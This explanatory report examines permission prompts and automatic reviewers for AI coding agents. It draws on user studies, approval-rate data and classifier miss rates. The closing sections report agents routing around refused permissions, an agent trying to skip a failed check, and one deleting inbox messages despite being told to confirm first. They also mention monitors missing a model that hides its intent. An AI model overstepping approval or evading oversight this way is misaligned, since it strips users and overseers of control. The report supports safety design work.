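Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click through by reflex. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

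A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. Suppose 1 permission prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, and users have no other reason to refuse. A user who refuses every dangerous action approves 99.9% of prompts, and one who approves without reading approves 100%. The difference is too small to separate good reviewers from bad ones, just as a hospital's override rate cannot show whether its doctors are careless.

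*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent that OpenAI built to replace the user's approval. It approved 99.1% of requests from OpenAI's own staff. If a reviewer that doesn't tire approves almost everything, a person who approves 97% may be looking at mostly harmless requests.

The rejected plans do not settle the question either, because users can reject a harmless plan if they prefer another approach. The 39% does show that users will disagree with the agent when they have something worth deciding.

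In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Many users therefore vary their attention with the risk.

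Deadlines also influenced the interviewees. One, with three hours to deliver some work, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. This is ordinary production pressure, not an emergency. The researchers recruited volunteers through contacts and social media, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

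A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

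| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands.

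Testers also seemed to pay less attention as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic does not mention whether the researchers chose at random when that command appeared. If they did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

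The 13.6% figure is probably too low for programmers working on their own code. The testers had no real project to lose and could reasonably assume a test environment was harmless. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, the testers missed so many that carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in an imaginary day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions were what Yan calls *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group was asked to approve each action. A second saw only the actions a model referred to them.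 A third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

| Group | Average prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model screened first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

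People who chose "never" saw fewer prompts, so the people answering the prompts were more permissive, but this cannot explain the whole difference in approval rates. For the airport lounge pass, 19 of the 31 people who saw the request approved it. If the other four in the group had all refused, the approval rate would still have been 54%, compared with 32% among people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps participants who had set a rule felt that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

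Some overreach was welcome. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The task had not included this call, but many travellers would appreciate it. Yan also recruited some of the third group separately, so participants were not assigned to groups entirely at random.

Participants in Yan's first group blocked 60% of the overreaching requests, while those in Anthropic's test blocked only 14% of the dangerous commands. One likely reason is that 7 of Yan's 18 requests should have been refused, so participants were often reminded to pay attention, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many good ones. Yan's plain-language description of each action probably also helped. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much either factor mattered.

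### What users do as they gain experience

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of a study by Anthropic, reports that among Claude Code accounts opened after 19 September 2025, the share of sessions run without any manual approval rose with the age of the account. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that the study covered millions of interactions, and that in the longest sessions the agent worked for more than 40 minutes without stopping.

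Anthropic interpreted the gradual change as growing trust. It also acknowledged that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to fit their existing preferences. People who disliked the agent's mistakes may also have stopped using it, leaving a higher share of trusting users among the older accounts.

The rise in interruptions is some evidence that users are not simply neglecting the agent, since a person who lets it run but steps in when something looks wrong is still supervising it. But part of the rise may occur just because there are no prompts. In Manual mode, a user can stop an unwanted action by refusing the prompt, while in a session without prompts the user has to interrupt to stop it.

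Interrupting an agent also protects less than refusing a prompt, because the agent can delete a directory before anyone has read the command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40% said they let them run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so some evidently do both, perhaps depending on the task.

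### How many users switch the prompts off

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had at some time used bypass mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

By June 2026, half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules so broad that they had the same effect. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had removed most of the protection; otherwise, about a quarter of all users had.

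These records do not show how often people were in danger. A session in bypass mode inside a sealed virtual machine may be safer than one in Manual mode on a company's main server. Anthropic did not report how many of the bypassed sessions ran in isolation.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff similarly allowed every command that began with the name of a common programming language. They argue that frequent prompts make people less safe by pushing them towards full access, overly broad rules and hurried approval.

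*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had allowed actions without prompting, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the command would do; some cases involved both. The reports cover only sessions in which something went wrong, so they cannot show whether bypassing prompts was riskier than answering them.

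### Replacing the user with a classifier

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, criticised commercial agents for offering users a choice between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they had little control over. Anthropic's auto mode is such a reviewer, though users can change which systems it trusts, which actions it blocks and which exceptions it makes.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about actions the first stage flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

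| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous and the rates for real overreach applied, about 1 block in 92 would be correct with the first stage alone, and about 1 in 6 with both stages. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

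False alarms also do less harm here than in a factory, because they go to the agent instead of a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. To illustrate how few interruptions remain, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. In manual mode, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

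A user who receives three prompts instead of 720 has much less reason for fatigue, but may still answer them poorly. In Yan's study, the group whose prompts a model had screened received a little over half as many prompts as the first group and approved slightly more of the overreach. The reduction at OpenAI was far larger, so it is unclear whether users there would answer the remaining prompts well.

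Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode ones. Users had chosen their own modes, so the difference may partly reflect who used auto mode and for what. The harm ratings also came from a model. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it is a poor guide to how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

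Both companies warn against relying on their reviewers completely, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The test in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands doesn't rule out this advice, because those people were answering routine prompts. None of these studies measured how well an expert reviews one important change with time to think. Anthropic's engineers conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who already checked every action carefully.

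### What carries over from older industries

Salerno and colleagues compare permission prompts with phone permissions and with browser warnings, which people notice less the more often they see them. They also draw on research into the misuse and disuse of automation. They do not discuss machine guards or plant interlocks, so extending the comparison to them is an inference.

The inference is strongest for nuisance alarms. Users learn to approve prompts that are nearly always harmless, and interruptions give them a reason to switch to another mode. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. The Philadelphia trial of a nearly hard stop suggests that making prompts harder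 to approve would have drawbacks too.

Approving a familiar prompt can also become normal because nothing bad has followed. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. This is the normalisation of deviance in the wider sense, although the user has often broken no rule. It also creates a problem for software that learns from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a company should not treat it as evidence that the user wants future requests approved automatically.

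There is less evidence on whether managers tolerate bypassing. Employers can disable bypass mode across an organisation, but Anthropic did not report how many had done so. A manager who leaves it available may have decided that staff use it safely in isolated environments, or may never have checked. When OpenAI found that its employees were using broad rules, it built a different reviewer instead of simply tolerating the practice.

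Anthropic reports that its business customers who use auto mode deliver about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The company does not show that auto mode caused the increase, and more productive teams may have adopted it first. But a manager who believes the figure has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, regardless of the safety data.

### One decision for thousands of users

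A factory worker who bridges a switch changes one machine, whereas a software update can change a safeguard for many users at once, as Tesla's reversible driver monitoring had already shown. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, it changed the safeguard for new sessions across whole subscription plans, except where users or administrators had chosen another setting. Its customer Garner Health used a central setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

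Central control can also undo bypasses. While a session is in auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, and restores it afterwards. No manufacturer could remove the spare door tongues from thousands of German machines in this way. But if a new version of the classifier overlooked some kind of dangerous action, every session that relied on it would quickly have the same gap, whereas tired users tend to miss different things at different times.

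Anthropic designed the classifier to deny an action if it receives no verdict from the company's server. This is safer than letting the action run unreviewed, but a server fault can then stop legitimate work, which would give users a reason to change modes.

Software can record every approval and mode change. Such a record would have helped at Formosa Plastics, where using the emergency air hose left no trace. But users may not have easy access to the record. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted lasting information or audit logs, and 46% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. A log of approvals also cannot show whether anyone read the prompts. Similarly, hospital computers could not detect that nurses were scanning a copy of a patient's barcode from a doorframe.

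Users often cannot see the hazard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A command can look routine while the program it starts does something destructive. Older industries had the same problem to a lesser degree. Operators at Chernobyl had no display of the reactivity margin, and the cleaner at Formosa could not see which reactor was running. Software designers can make hazards visible more cheaply than plant engineers can, for example by stating in the prompt whether the user can undo the action, as Salerno and colleagues suggest.

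### When the guarded system looks for another way

Unlike a valve held shut by an interlock, an agent that is refused permission may try another route. One of the interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another route, for instance when it can finish a task without opening a private file, but this is a problem when they meant to reject the whole approach.

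Trębacz and colleagues explain that developers optimise the main agent to complete the task, which pushes it to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. In older industries, only people are under pressure to finish. With a coding agent, both the user and the agent can have a reason to bypass the safeguard. Anthropic recorded an internal case in which an agent tried to skip a failed check before releasing software. The company attributes such behaviour to eagerness to help, and reported that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice.

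The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It also does not see the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. These limits make it more independent than the second key holder at many plants, but they also mean it sometimes lacks information, such as where the agent found the name of a job it is trying to delete. When the classifier approves a dangerous action, it has usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user consented.

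By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from changing its own permissions or starting another agent without approval or a sandbox. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user. The user cannot change these limits.

OpenAI's reviewer examines only actions that leave the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

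Telling an agent what not to do is a weaker safeguard than enforcing a rule outside it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, but it has to reread them each time. If the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set a limit, the limit can be lost without anyone deciding to remove it. Anthropic therefore tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.
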